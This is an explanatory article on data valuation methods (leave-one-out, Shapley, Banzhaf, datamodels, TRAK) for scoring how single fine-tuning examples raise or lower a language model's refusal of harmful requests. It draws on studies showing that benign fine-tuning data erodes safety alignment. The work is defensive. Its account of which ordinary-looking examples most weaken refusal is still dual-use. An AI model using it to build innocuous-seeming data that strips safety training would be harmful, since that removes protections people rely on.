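# Assigning safety value to individual fine-tuning examples with data valuation methods

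## What does it mean for one training example to add to or subtract from refusal?

Data valuation is a branch of machine learning that measures how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. Its early uses included finding mislabelled data and calculating fair payment for people who supply data. The same methods can in principle measure an example's contribution to safety, by estimating how much more or less likely it made a language model to refuse requests for help with something harmful.

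In fine-tuning, a developer takes a finished chat model and trains it further on a smaller dataset. Each example pairs a prompt with the response the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make these responses more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(response | prompt) over all the examples. This objective doesn't include refusal unless some of the responses are refusals. The model's makers trained it to refuse at an earlier stage, and fine-tuning changes the weights that refusal depends on.

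### How harmless data came under suspicion

Research on this subject began with a finding about whole datasets. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score every answer for harm from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers scoring 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly did somewhat less damage. This share is a form of attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer.

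Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning on school maths problems, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to audio models.

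Training examples can also add to refusal. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate was 31.8%. Adding 250 refusal demonstrations (examples that pair a harmful prompt with a refusal) to the training data lowered the rate to 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%.

### From datasets to single examples

To get from a dataset to one example, one needs a function defined on sets of examples. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, build theirs from a training set, a learning algorithm and a performance metric. Applied to refusal, the utility v(S) is the score that a model gets on a chosen safety test after fine-tuning on the set of examples S. Finding v(S) for a single S takes a complete fine-tuning run followed by a test. The marginal contribution of example i to a set S that lacks it is

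v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

and the leave-one-out effect is the special case in which S is everything else in the full dataset D:

v(D) − v(D \ {i}).

By convention here, v rises as the model becomes safer. When the test yields an ASR, v is the negative of that ASR. An example with a positive safety value therefore strengthens refusal, and one with a negative value weakens it. Much of the literature on dangerous fine-tuning data uses the opposite sign, so the riskiest examples get the highest scores.

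The refusal demonstrations above show why the set S matters. The first 250 added 10.0 percentage points of safety, the next 250 added 2.1, and the last 500 subtracted 2.4, though that last figure may be noise. One would expect the drop from 10.0 to 2.1 if later demonstrations mostly repeat what earlier ones taught.

Leave-one-out can undervalue redundant examples. If a dataset holds two nearly identical refusal demonstrations, deleting either one may change nothing because the other remains. Both then get a value near zero, even if deleting both would seriously weaken refusal. One response is the Shapley value, which averages an example's marginal contribution over all orders in which the examples could be added.

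The other difficulty is the number of training runs required. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, say that computing every leave-one-out effect in a dataset of n examples takes n + 1 runs, or 5,001 for 5,000 examples. Even this count assumes that training is deterministic, but training on the same data can produce different models. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes values obtained by retraining as highly unstable for this reason.

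An example's safety value also depends on the training method. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR was 2.4%, slightly lower than before fine-tuning. By the definition above, 100 harmless examples were jointly worth about −69 points under full fine-tuning and about +4 under LoRA, though the two set-ups also differed in learning rate and batch size. With LoRA, 5,000 examples still raised the ASR to 44.8%, so the method did not make the data harmless in general.

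### The choice of utility

The most direct utility is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model declines to answer. Researchers often estimate it by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), they usually use a judge, a second model that classifies each answer as harmful or not. If every answer were either a refusal or harmful, the two rates would add up to 100% and the choice between them would not matter.

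The refusal rate and ASR do not add up to 100%. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) applied both measures to the same fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. On average, 94.6% of answers contained no refusal phrase, but the judge gave only 71.0% its top score for harm. Roughly a quarter of the answers were therefore neither clear refusals nor fully harmful. A training example that turns refusals into vague answers would have a clearly negative value under the refusal rate and a value near zero under ASR. ASRs from different studies are also not directly comparable, because the judges and test prompts differ. That study used GPT-3.5 as its judge, while Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini.

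A third option is the average log-probability that the model assigns to a refusal, over a set of harmful prompts. This can change even when both rates stay the same. Suppose that the model always produces its most probable answer, and that adding a training example lowers the probability of refusing some prompt from 0.98 to 0.90. The model still refuses, so the refusal rate is unchanged, but the log-probability falls from −0.02 to −0.11. Several more examples of the same kind might bring the probability just below one half, and a valuation based on the refusal rate would then attribute the entire change to the last of them. Rates are also coarse. With 330 test prompts, the smallest possible change is 0.3 percentage points, which is probably far more than one example among thousands contributes.

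Guo and colleagues use a closely related measure. They take the model's raw score for the most likely refusal word at the start of an answer and subtract its score for the most likely compliance word. A positive margin means the refusal word is more likely. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal signal was still present inside the model, but the compliance signal was now stronger. They used the margin to study the mechanism, but it would work equally well as v(S).

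There is evidence that damage builds up before behaviour changes much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights moved in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. Early in training, this distance grew from 0 to 6.0, while a safety score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, and the safety score fell below 1.0. An ASR measured midway would have missed most of the effect of the early training.

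The log-probability also has a weakness, because it depends on the refusal wording someone chooses. It gives a low score to a model that refuses in other words and a high score to one that apologizes and then complies. It seems sensible to compute values with the log-probability, since it is continuous and shows small effects, and to confirm any conclusion about groups of examples with a judged ASR.

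None of these utilities penalises a model for refusing everything. Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, has to be measured on a separate test set. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses 110 innocent requests with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill time", and counts how many a model refuses. If a refusal demonstration raises both refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal by two points, a utility measured only on harmful prompts counts just the improvement. A utility that subtracts over-refusal from refusal gives the example a value of zero, the same as an example that changes neither rate. Using a separate utility for each rate and reporting both values would show both effects.

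### Content, resemblance and effect

Safety value concerns only whether training on an example changes refusal. Whether the example has harmful content and whether it resembles harmful data are separate questions. A reader or a moderation classifier can judge the content without using the model being fine-tuned. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) criticize such classifiers for ignoring what an example does in training.

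Fine-tuning examples with harmless content can still make a model refuse less. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 maths examples from Alpaca and got an attack success rate of 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for 100 examples drawn at random. No content filter would flag unit conversions, but they count as safety-degrading examples here, at least for that model and training recipe.

Refusal demonstrations are the reverse case, because they strengthen refusal even though their prompts are harmful and their vocabulary overlaps with that of truly harmful examples. Methods that rely on resemblance often get them wrong. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 harmful examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well various methods found them. They scored each method by AUPRC, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a ranking puts the harmful examples first. Representation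 similarity, which compares the hidden states (internal activations) that different examples produce in the model, scored 0.989 on Llama-3.1-8B. When the harmless portion included refusal demonstrations, its score dropped to 0.585, while the best content classifier's fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) note more generally that such similarity is effective at finding related data but does not establish causation.

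### Three ways to check a ranking

Measuring every leave-one-out effect takes too much compute for datasets of this size, so researchers test rankings indirectly. The test closest to the definition is to remove the examples a method flags, fine-tune again, and see whether the model has become safer. This measures the value of the flagged group, which may not equal the sum of the individual values. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples often have a larger effect together than their separate effects suggest.

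Another check is to fine-tune only on the top-ranked or only on the bottom-ranked examples. He et al. ranked Alpaca examples with a gradient score, which compares the weight update that an example would cause with the updates that would make known harmful or safe responses more likely. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples ranked riskiest produced an ASR of 66.5%, compared with 3.8% for the 100 ranked safest. Testing both ends was important because an earlier version of the score, which used only harmful responses for comparison, gave 46.6% for the examples it ranked riskiest but 53.1% for those it ranked safest.

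A ranking can also put examples in the wrong order in the middle. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples from each ranking, taken at successive levels. When they ranked examples by hidden states, the attack success rates from the riskiest set to the safest were 84%, 71%, 13%, 19% and 1%. With their own gradient-based score, the rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The hidden-state ranking separated the extremes better, but only the gradient-based ranking put all five sets in the right order.

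Even a correct ranking does not make the lowest-ranked examples safe. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples that a similar gradient score ranked lowest, the ASR still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Any check of this type also measures only what examples do in a small set, and their marginal contributions may be quite different in a full dataset with thousands of others.

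The check that takes the least compute, because it requires no retraining, is to plant known harmful examples in a clean dataset and count how many a method recovers, as in the AUPRC figures above. Pan and colleagues made a demanding version, with 97 harmful examples and 127 refusal demonstrations among about 41,600 ordinary conversations. But the examples are labeled only by content, so a method gets no credit for finding a harmless-looking example that weakens refusal, and is penalized for ranking it above a harmful one that has little effect.

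The method that recovers planted examples best may not lower ASR the most when its top-ranked examples are removed. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity recovered the planted examples far better than a gradient score called LESS (0.989 against 0.627) when the data contained no refusal demonstrations. But when they removed each method's 30 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again, ASR was lower with LESS on all three test sets (22.7% against 29.3%, 72.0% against 80.0%, and 55.3% against 74.0%).

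LESS may have found the examples that really mattered, but the gaps between the two methods could also be due to chance. On the last of those test sets, the model had an ASR of 60.0% with nothing removed. Representation similarity had recovered the planted examples there almost perfectly, so nearly all of the 30 it removed must have been harmful, yet removing them apparently raised ASR by 14 points. Chance differences between training runs are a likelier explanation than any benefit from the harmful data. The reported figures average over repeated answers from the trained models, which doesn't reduce such differences, and the 14-point increase is as large as most of the gaps between the two methods.

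## How does the Shapley value divide a change in refusal among examples?

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a group's total earnings among its members. In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou applied it to machine learning under the name Data Shapley, treating training examples as the members and the trained model's score as the earnings. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) made the same proposal, as a way to share profits among data contributors and set compensation after data breaches. When the score is a refusal rate, the rule divides the change that fine-tuning causes in that rate, which is often a decrease.

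### The formula

For an example i in a dataset D of n examples, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of examples that does not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is a weight, which comes from counting orders. Suppose that someone builds up the dataset one example at a time. There are n! possible orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them the examples that come before i are exactly those in S. The weighted sum is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all orders.

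These orders are unrelated to the sequence in which a model sees its training data, since every fine-tuning run starts from the same chat model and uses all of S. The empty set also has a utility. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) sets it to the model's score before alignment training. Here it is the chat model's refusal rate before fine-tuning, which is usually high.

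### Three examples worked through

Suppose a dataset has three examples, with invented refusal rates. A is a refusal demonstration. B and C are nearly identical harmless answers, and both weaken refusal.

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 90 |
| A | 94 |
| B | 80 |
| C | 80 |
| A and B | 88 |
| A and C | 88 |
| B and C | 78 |
| A, B and C | 85 |

Three examples can be added in six orders. In the order B, A, C, for instance, adding B lowers the refusal rate from 90 to 80, adding A raises it to 88, and adding C lowers it to 85.

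| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +4 | −6 | −3 |
| A, C, B | +4 | −3 | −6 |
| B, A, C | +8 | −10 | −3 |
| B, C, A | +7 | −10 | −2 |
| C, A, B | +8 | −3 | −10 |
| C, B, A | +7 | −2 | −10 |
| Average | +6.33 | −5.67 | −5.67 |

Every row adds up to −5, the change from 90% to 85%, so the averages do too. The leave-one-out effects are +7 for A and −3 each for B and C, which add up to +1. Someone relying on that sum would conclude that the dataset had made the model slightly safer, even though refusal fell by five points.

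Duplication explains half of this six-point gap. With A present, adding one of B and C lowers refusal from 94% to 88%, and adding the other lowers it to 85%, a joint loss of nine points. Either example alone causes most of that loss, so removing one while the other remains changes refusal by only three points. The two leave-one-out effects therefore account for only six of the nine points. The other half of the gap comes from A, which adds four points to the original model but seven when B and C are present, because there is more lost refusal to restore. Leave-one-out uses only the seven-point effect.

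### The axioms, applied to refusal

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four axioms. One of them, efficiency, requires the values to add up to the total change, v(D) − v(∅), so an auditor can attribute the whole five-point fall, with −11.33 going to B and C together and +6.33 to A.

Symmetry means that two examples get the same value if they change refusal equally when added to any set of the other examples. B and C meet this condition. An example's content affects its value only through its effect on refusal, so a unit conversion and a poem would get equal values if they lowered refusal equally in every set.

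The null player axiom gives an example a value of zero if adding it never changes refusal, whatever else is in the data. This condition is much stricter than having a leave-one-out effect of zero. The near-identical refusal demonstrations that leave-one-out undervalues don't meet it, because each would raise refusal in a set that lacked the other. Both therefore get credit.

Linearity is probably the most useful of the four in practice. If a utility is a weighted sum of several scores, an example's value is the same weighted sum of its values for each score. A refusal rate is an average over test prompts, so an example's value is the average of its values for the individual prompts. One set of training runs could therefore give separate values for different topics, such as weapons and fraud. Separate values for refusal and over-refusal could also be combined later, with any choice of weights.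 Linearity doesn't cover utilities that aren't weighted sums, such as the refusal rate in a model's worst category.

Symmetry, additivity (the main part of linearity) and the null player condition determine the Shapley value only when combined with efficiency. The Banzhaf value, described below, satisfies the first three conditions but is not a multiple of the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou listed only those three and stated, incorrectly, that they fix the formula up to a constant factor.

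The axioms also take the utility as given. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that much of the result therefore depends on unjustified choices. One such choice is how to train on very small sets. A fixed number of passes gives a set of five examples almost no training updates, while a fixed number of updates repeats them hundreds of times. Developers could defend either method, and both could produce the same model from the full dataset, but the values would differ. The Shapley formula gives every set size the same total weight, 1/n, so sets smaller than a tenth of the dataset receive about a tenth of the weight.

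Diehl and Wilson measured the consequences on five ordinary prediction tasks, none involving language models. They varied the treatment of small sets, the scale of the score, and the relative weight of two kinds of error. Each time, between 2% and 5% of the data points moved into or out of the bottom tenth, which a filter would delete. That seems tolerable for cleaning a dataset, but it is more serious when an audit is used to blame a particular example or supplier, especially since they also show that a dishonest evaluator can, with little computation, search for the utility that most favours a chosen group.

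### Giving up efficiency

A semivalue is a value that satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom, but not necessarily efficiency. Every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of S. Leave-one-out is the semivalue that puts all its weight on the largest set.

*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) gives the usual argument for dropping efficiency, which is that most uses of data values need only a ranking, and doubling every value changes the sum but not the order. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) adds that a model's score is often not money, so there may be no total that must be fully distributed. Both arguments are sound for filtering, but they show only that efficiency is unnecessary and leave open which semivalue ranks examples best.

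Kwon and Zou prefer to put more weight on small sets, because adding one example to a large set makes little difference, and noise can easily hide that difference. They tested this on classification datasets of 200 points with a tenth of the labels flipped. Once the sets held more than 150 points, the average contributions of mislabelled and correct points could no longer be told apart. Their Beta Shapley values set the weights with two parameters, α and β. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, a larger α shifts weight towards small sets, and a larger β brings the result closer to leave-one-out.

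The Banzhaf value gives the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, to each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets that lack example i:

β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

A's marginal contributions are +4 to the empty set, +8 to B, +8 to C, and +7 to B and C together. Their plain average is +6.75. Wang and Jia recommend this value mainly because its rankings tolerate more noise in the utility than those of any other semivalue.

| | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Beta(4,1) |
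|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7.00 | +6.33 | +6.75 | +5.27 |
| B | −3.00 | −5.67 | −5.25 | −7.93 |
| C | −3.00 | −5.67 | −5.25 | −7.93 |
| Sum | +1.00 | −5.00 | −3.75 | −10.60 |

All four methods rank A first and B and C tied for last, but they differ on whether A's benefit is larger than B's harm. Beta(4,1) gives B the lowest value because it puts two thirds of its weight on the empty set, where adding B lowers refusal by ten points.

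The choice of weights matters more with a realistic dataset because it determines the subset sizes at which each example's effect is measured. Most subsets of a 5,000-example dataset contain about half the examples, so about 95% of the Banzhaf value's weight falls on subsets of roughly 2,430 to 2,570 examples. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing an example from the full dataset, and Beta(4,1) puts most of its weight on small subsets. A developer picking 100 examples has reason to use a different semivalue from one removing 100 of the 5,000, and neither has much reason to require efficiency.

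### Fair shares and decisions about deletion

Dividing responsibility for a change differs from predicting the effect of a deletion. If the developer in the example deletes B, refusal rises from 85% to 88%. Leave-one-out predicts this exactly, whereas subtracting B's Shapley value would predict 90.67%. If the developer deletes both B and C, refusal rises to 94%. Adding up the leave-one-out effects predicts 91%, which is too low, and adding up the Shapley values predicts 96.33%, which is too high.

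Shapley values depend on how the data is divided into examples. Treating B and C as a single example with the same joint effect would change their combined value from −11.33 to −10.5 and lower A's from 6.33 to 5.5, even though the data and the trained models would stay the same.

Researchers have nonetheless often selected data by keeping the examples with the highest Shapley values. The results have been inconsistent, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. A utility function on n examples consists of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty set, and the Shapley formula reduces these to n. With 20 examples, it reduces over a million numbers to 20. Very different utility functions can therefore produce identical Shapley values.

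Their illustration has three data owners and a test set drawn equally from three sources. In the first case, each owner holds data from a different source, so any set of owners scores 1/3 per member. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both hold the same data from two sources, and owner 3 holds data from the third. All three owners have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But owners 1 and 2 together score 2/3 in both cases, while owners 1 and 3 together score 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second. One cannot tell from the Shapley values that owners 1 and 3 may be the better pair. The same could happen with refusal demonstrations if two covered the same kinds of harmful request and a third covered a kind they missed.

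Wang and colleagues' general theorem applies to any procedure that uses only Shapley values to decide which of two datasets has the higher utility. The procedure's worst-case accuracy when the first dataset is at least as good and its worst-case accuracy when the second is better add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit holds for leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value. However, the theorem considers the worst case over all possible utility functions, and refusal after fine-tuning is presumably far more regular than an arbitrary utility function.

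Wang and colleagues also prove that selecting the examples with the highest Shapley values works under either of two conditions. The first is that the data divide into good and bad examples, and replacing a bad one with a good one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the set. If there are k good examples, the k top-ranked examples then form the best set of that size. The second condition is that the utility has the form v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), where each example in S has a fixed weight wᵢ and f is an increasing function. The top-ranked examples then form the best set at every size. An S-shaped f would suit a refusal rate, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

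The three-example dataset fails this second condition. Adding A and C to the original model lowers refusal from 90% to 88%, so their weights would have to sum to less than zero, but adding them to B raises refusal from 80% to 85%, which would require a sum greater than zero. The Shapley ranking still picks the best single example (A) and the best pair (A with either B or C), which shows that the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

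In experiments with logistic regression, a simple classifier, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on varying shares of the data. On clean data, the sets chosen by Shapley value did at best slightly better than the average random set, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, they came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random sets. By analogy, Shapley values should work well for removing openly harmful answers from an otherwise ordinary dataset. They should be less useful when every example looks harmless and the examples differ only in how much they weaken refusal, which is the case that makes data valuation attractive for safety.

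### Duplicates and diminishing returns

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a more specific account of the failures in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*. They study utilities that never fall when an example is added and that show diminishing returns. For each example, they divide the utility it adds to all the others by the utility it adds on its own. The curvature c is one minus the smallest of these ratios. The k examples ranked highest by any semivalue then have at least (1 − c)² of the utility of the best possible set of k.

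This guarantee can be very weak. The first 250 refusal demonstrations from Qi and colleagues added 10.0 points, while the next 250 added only 2.1. If we treat each batch as one example and assume both are equally useful alone, c is 0.79 and the guarantee is about 4% of the optimum. There is no guarantee for a dataset that also contains examples that degrade safety, because adding them lowers the utility.

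Actual performance is better than the guarantee. Chi and colleagues computed the best possible order in which to add the data on eight small datasets, and the best existing method fell short of it by 8% to 24%. That method was Shapley or Beta Shapley on five datasets, but random selection on one.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the problem to averaging over the whole test set. Near-duplicates that help with the same test items have similarly high values, so a ranking selects all of them and neglects the other items. They instead compute a separate Shapley value for each test item, which requires no further training because the Shapley value is linear. They then choose examples one at a time, giving less credit for helping with an item the more the examples already chosen cover it. For example, a tenth refusal demonstration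 about weapons would receive little credit if the first nine already made the model refuse the weapons prompts in the test set, and a demonstration about fraud would be chosen instead.

This method selected better data than plain Data Shapley throughout their experiments, including one in which they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the language models, they approximated Shapley values using a substitute for retraining that takes less compute, and they measured accuracy on the task, not refusal. Their theory also assumes that an example's nonzero effects on any one test item always have the same sign. A and C satisfy a version of this assumption in the table above, where A raises refusal in every set and C lowers it. An example that weakened refusal alone but strengthened it alongside certain others would violate the assumption.

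## How does a datamodel predict refusal from the examples included?

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a trained model's behaviour from a list of the examples in its training set. A datamodel of refusal would predict v(S) without anyone having to fine-tune a model on S. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) proposed the idea for image classifiers in *Datamodels*. They treat training and testing together as a black box that takes a training set and returns a test result, and they fit a function that imitates it. The function's input records only whether each example is present, not what it contains.

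### The procedure

Suppose a developer has a fine-tuning dataset D of n examples. The developer draws a random subset, say half of D, fine-tunes the chat model on it and measures the utility. The record of this run is the utility and a row of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each example in the subset. After m runs on different random subsets there are m rows and m outcomes. Ilyas and colleagues fit a linear function to such records,

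g(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ,

where the sum runs over the examples in S. They choose the weights that minimise

(1/m) Σ [ g(Sⱼ) − v(Sⱼ) ]² + λ Σ |θᵢ|.

The weight θᵢ serves as the safety value of example i. The λ term is a sparsity penalty, which sets a weight to zero unless the example clearly helps to predict the outcome. Ilyas and colleagues hold back some runs to choose λ and others to test the datamodel on new subsets.

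The penalty makes predictions much more accurate. CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets tested, has 50,000 small training photographs, so there are 50,000 weights to estimate. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 runs predicted results for new subsets less accurately than a fit to 10,000 runs with the best λ.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on FMoW, a collection of 21,404 satellite images, at an inclusion rate of 50%. They did the same at other inclusion rates, which give different weights, and trained about four million networks in all. They could train this many because the networks were tiny, and each CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU.

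The linear datamodel's predictions correlated at above 0.99 with the true outputs, averaged over 100 networks trained on the same subset. It also worked for subsets that were not random. When Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 selected images from the full dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on FMoW. These figures pool removals of very different sizes, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. For a fifth of the test images they studied, removing fewer than 40 training images picked by the datamodel was enough to cause a wrong classification, which is a more telling result. With the best rival method, the number was above 600.

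Ilyas and colleagues used a margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. They preferred this to recording whether each answer was right or wrong, which discards the network's confidence and suits least squares poorly. Guo and colleagues measured a closely analogous margin between refusal and compliance words. Each original datamodel covers a single test image, but the same trained networks can be used to fit all of them. One set of fine-tuning runs could likewise give a separate datamodel for every harmful prompt.

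### Why the slopes are Banzhaf values

The three-example dataset from the discussion of Shapley values has only eight subsets, so we can fit a datamodel to all of them. Unpenalized least squares on the eight refusal rates gives an intercept of 87.25 and slopes of +6.75 for A and −5.25 each for B and C.

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Refusal rate (%) | Datamodel's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
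| none | 90 | 87.25 |
| A | 94 | 94.00 |
| B | 80 | 82.00 |
| C | 80 | 82.00 |
| A and B | 88 | 88.75 |
| A and C | 88 | 88.75 |
| B and C | 78 | 76.75 |
| A, B and C | 85 | 83.50 |

The slopes equal the Banzhaf values, and would for any refusal rates in the table. The eight sets form four pairs, and the sets in each pair differ only in whether they contain A. B and C therefore appear equally often in the sets with A and the sets without it, so A's slope is the difference between the two average refusal rates, 88.75 − 82 = 6.75. This difference is also the equally weighted average of v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S) over all sets S without A, which is the definition of A's Banzhaf value.

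*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any number of examples and any utility. It presents the regression as new, but *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) had already attributed the least-squares link to earlier work by Hammer and Holzman and by Grabisch and colleagues. Shapley values also come from a best linear fit, as *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains, but that fit must weight each subset according to its size. Choosing between the two values therefore means choosing which subsets the linear function should fit most closely.

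A datamodel fitted to real fine-tuning runs would only approximate Banzhaf values, since it uses a sample of the subsets and the penalty shrinks its weights.

For the full dataset, the prediction of 83.5% is 1.5 points too low. More runs could not correct this, because the fit already uses every subset. The error comes from the linear form. B and C are near-duplicates, so together they lower refusal by 12 points from the original 90%, not by the 20 points that their separate effects add up to. A linear function has to give C the same effect whether or not B is present, so C's coefficient of −5.25 is a compromise between the large drop C causes without B and the small drop it causes with B. This compromise can even make the datamodel predict a change in the wrong direction. It predicts that fine-tuning on A and B raises refusal from 87.25% to 88.75%, but refusal actually falls from 90% to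 88%.

### What a high LDS proves

Researchers usually grade a set of values by its linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw new random subsets, typically all of the same size, then retrain the model on each subset and add up the values of that subset's examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the measured utilities. It is 1 if the sums rank all the subsets correctly and about 0 if they do no better than chance. With several test prompts, researchers average the LDS across them.

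Across the eight sets in the table, the rank correlation is 0.93, despite the wrong prediction about A and B.

An LDS does carry some information about single examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the utility is linear and training adds no noise, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual utility over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true values of the examples. At a correlation of 0.95, the typical error in one value is about 0.31 standard deviations of the true values, after the best rescaling. This is accurate enough to pick out extreme examples, but not to tell whether an example with a value near zero strengthens or weakens refusal. At a correlation of 0.4, the typical error is 0.92 standard deviations, almost as large as the spread of the true values.

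If all the test subsets have the same size, even a perfect LDS also doesn't show whether a given example strengthens or weakens refusal, only how it compares with the other examples. This is because adding a constant to every value raises every sum equally and leaves the LDS unchanged. In the three-example dataset, adding 7 points to each value would make B and C look like examples that strengthen refusal, without lowering the LDS.

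The same gap appears when a datamodel is fitted to training subsets that each contain exactly half the examples. If all examples weaken refusal equally, their shared effect can't be distinguished from a lower intercept. The sparsity penalty favors small weights, so it places the median example at zero. This seems harmless for photographs. But in a dataset such as Alpaca, where even the 100 lowest-risk examples did serious damage in Guo and colleagues' experiment, a typical example could weaken refusal and still receive a value of zero. Drawing subsets of widely varying sizes would let the fit separate the shared effect from the intercept.

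The LDS can be low even when the values are good, because part of the variation in utility comes from the seed, and no function of the examples alone can predict that part.

### The bill for 10,000 examples

Ilyas and colleagues trained six networks per example on CIFAR-10 and seven per example on FMoW at the 50% inclusion rate. At the same ratios, 10,000 fine-tuning examples would require 60,000 to 70,000 runs, each on 5,000 of the examples. If a run and its safety test took 15 minutes on one GPU, 60,000 runs would take 15,000 GPU-hours, or 78 days on a machine with eight GPUs. Leave-one-out would need only 10,001 runs, but each would measure the effect of just one example, while a run on a random half of the data provides information about every example. Noise between runs could also easily hide the effect of a single example.

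Theory gives a similar order of magnitude. Liu and colleagues show that a fit without a penalty needs at least n independent runs, where n is the number of examples, and that a number of runs proportional to n log n is enough to bound the error. For 10,000 examples, n log n is about 92,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

The sparsity penalty might considerably reduce the number of runs needed. The CIFAR-10 fit to 10,000 runs used one run for every five images, which would correspond to 2,000 runs here, or 500 GPU-hours. But this reduction depends on most examples having almost no effect on the outcome. A model's prediction for a photograph of a frog probably depends on a modest number of similar training photographs, while refusal may erode through small contributions from thousands of ordinary answers. If so, the penalty would remove much of the effect the datamodel is supposed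 to measure.

### Replacing the model with a linear one

*TRAK* (2023) avoids most of the retraining by replacing the network with a simpler model, for which a formula gives the effect of removing training examples. It starts from a trained network and treats its output as a linear function of small changes in the weights. It represents each training example by its gradient, which lists how much the output would change with a small change to each weight. For a language model this list has billions of entries, so TRAK compresses it to a few thousand numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the similarities between examples.

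Training the simplified model on these short lists amounts to logistic regression, for which a standard formula approximates the effect of removing any example. The formula compares the gradients of a training example and a test prompt but, unlike plain gradient similarity, discounts directions that many training examples share. TRAK then averages the results over several trained networks and sets the smallest values to zero.

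The procedure takes far less compute than a regression datamodel, but its predictions can be poor. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested TRAK and another approximation by removing a random 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and true losses was only about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a small Google language model they instruction-tuned with LoRA, neither method did better than guessing. Their test asked how one particular model with a fixed seed would have changed, which is harder to predict than an average over seeds, but the results are discouraging for anyone hoping to audit a single fine-tuned model.

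### Differentiating through the training run

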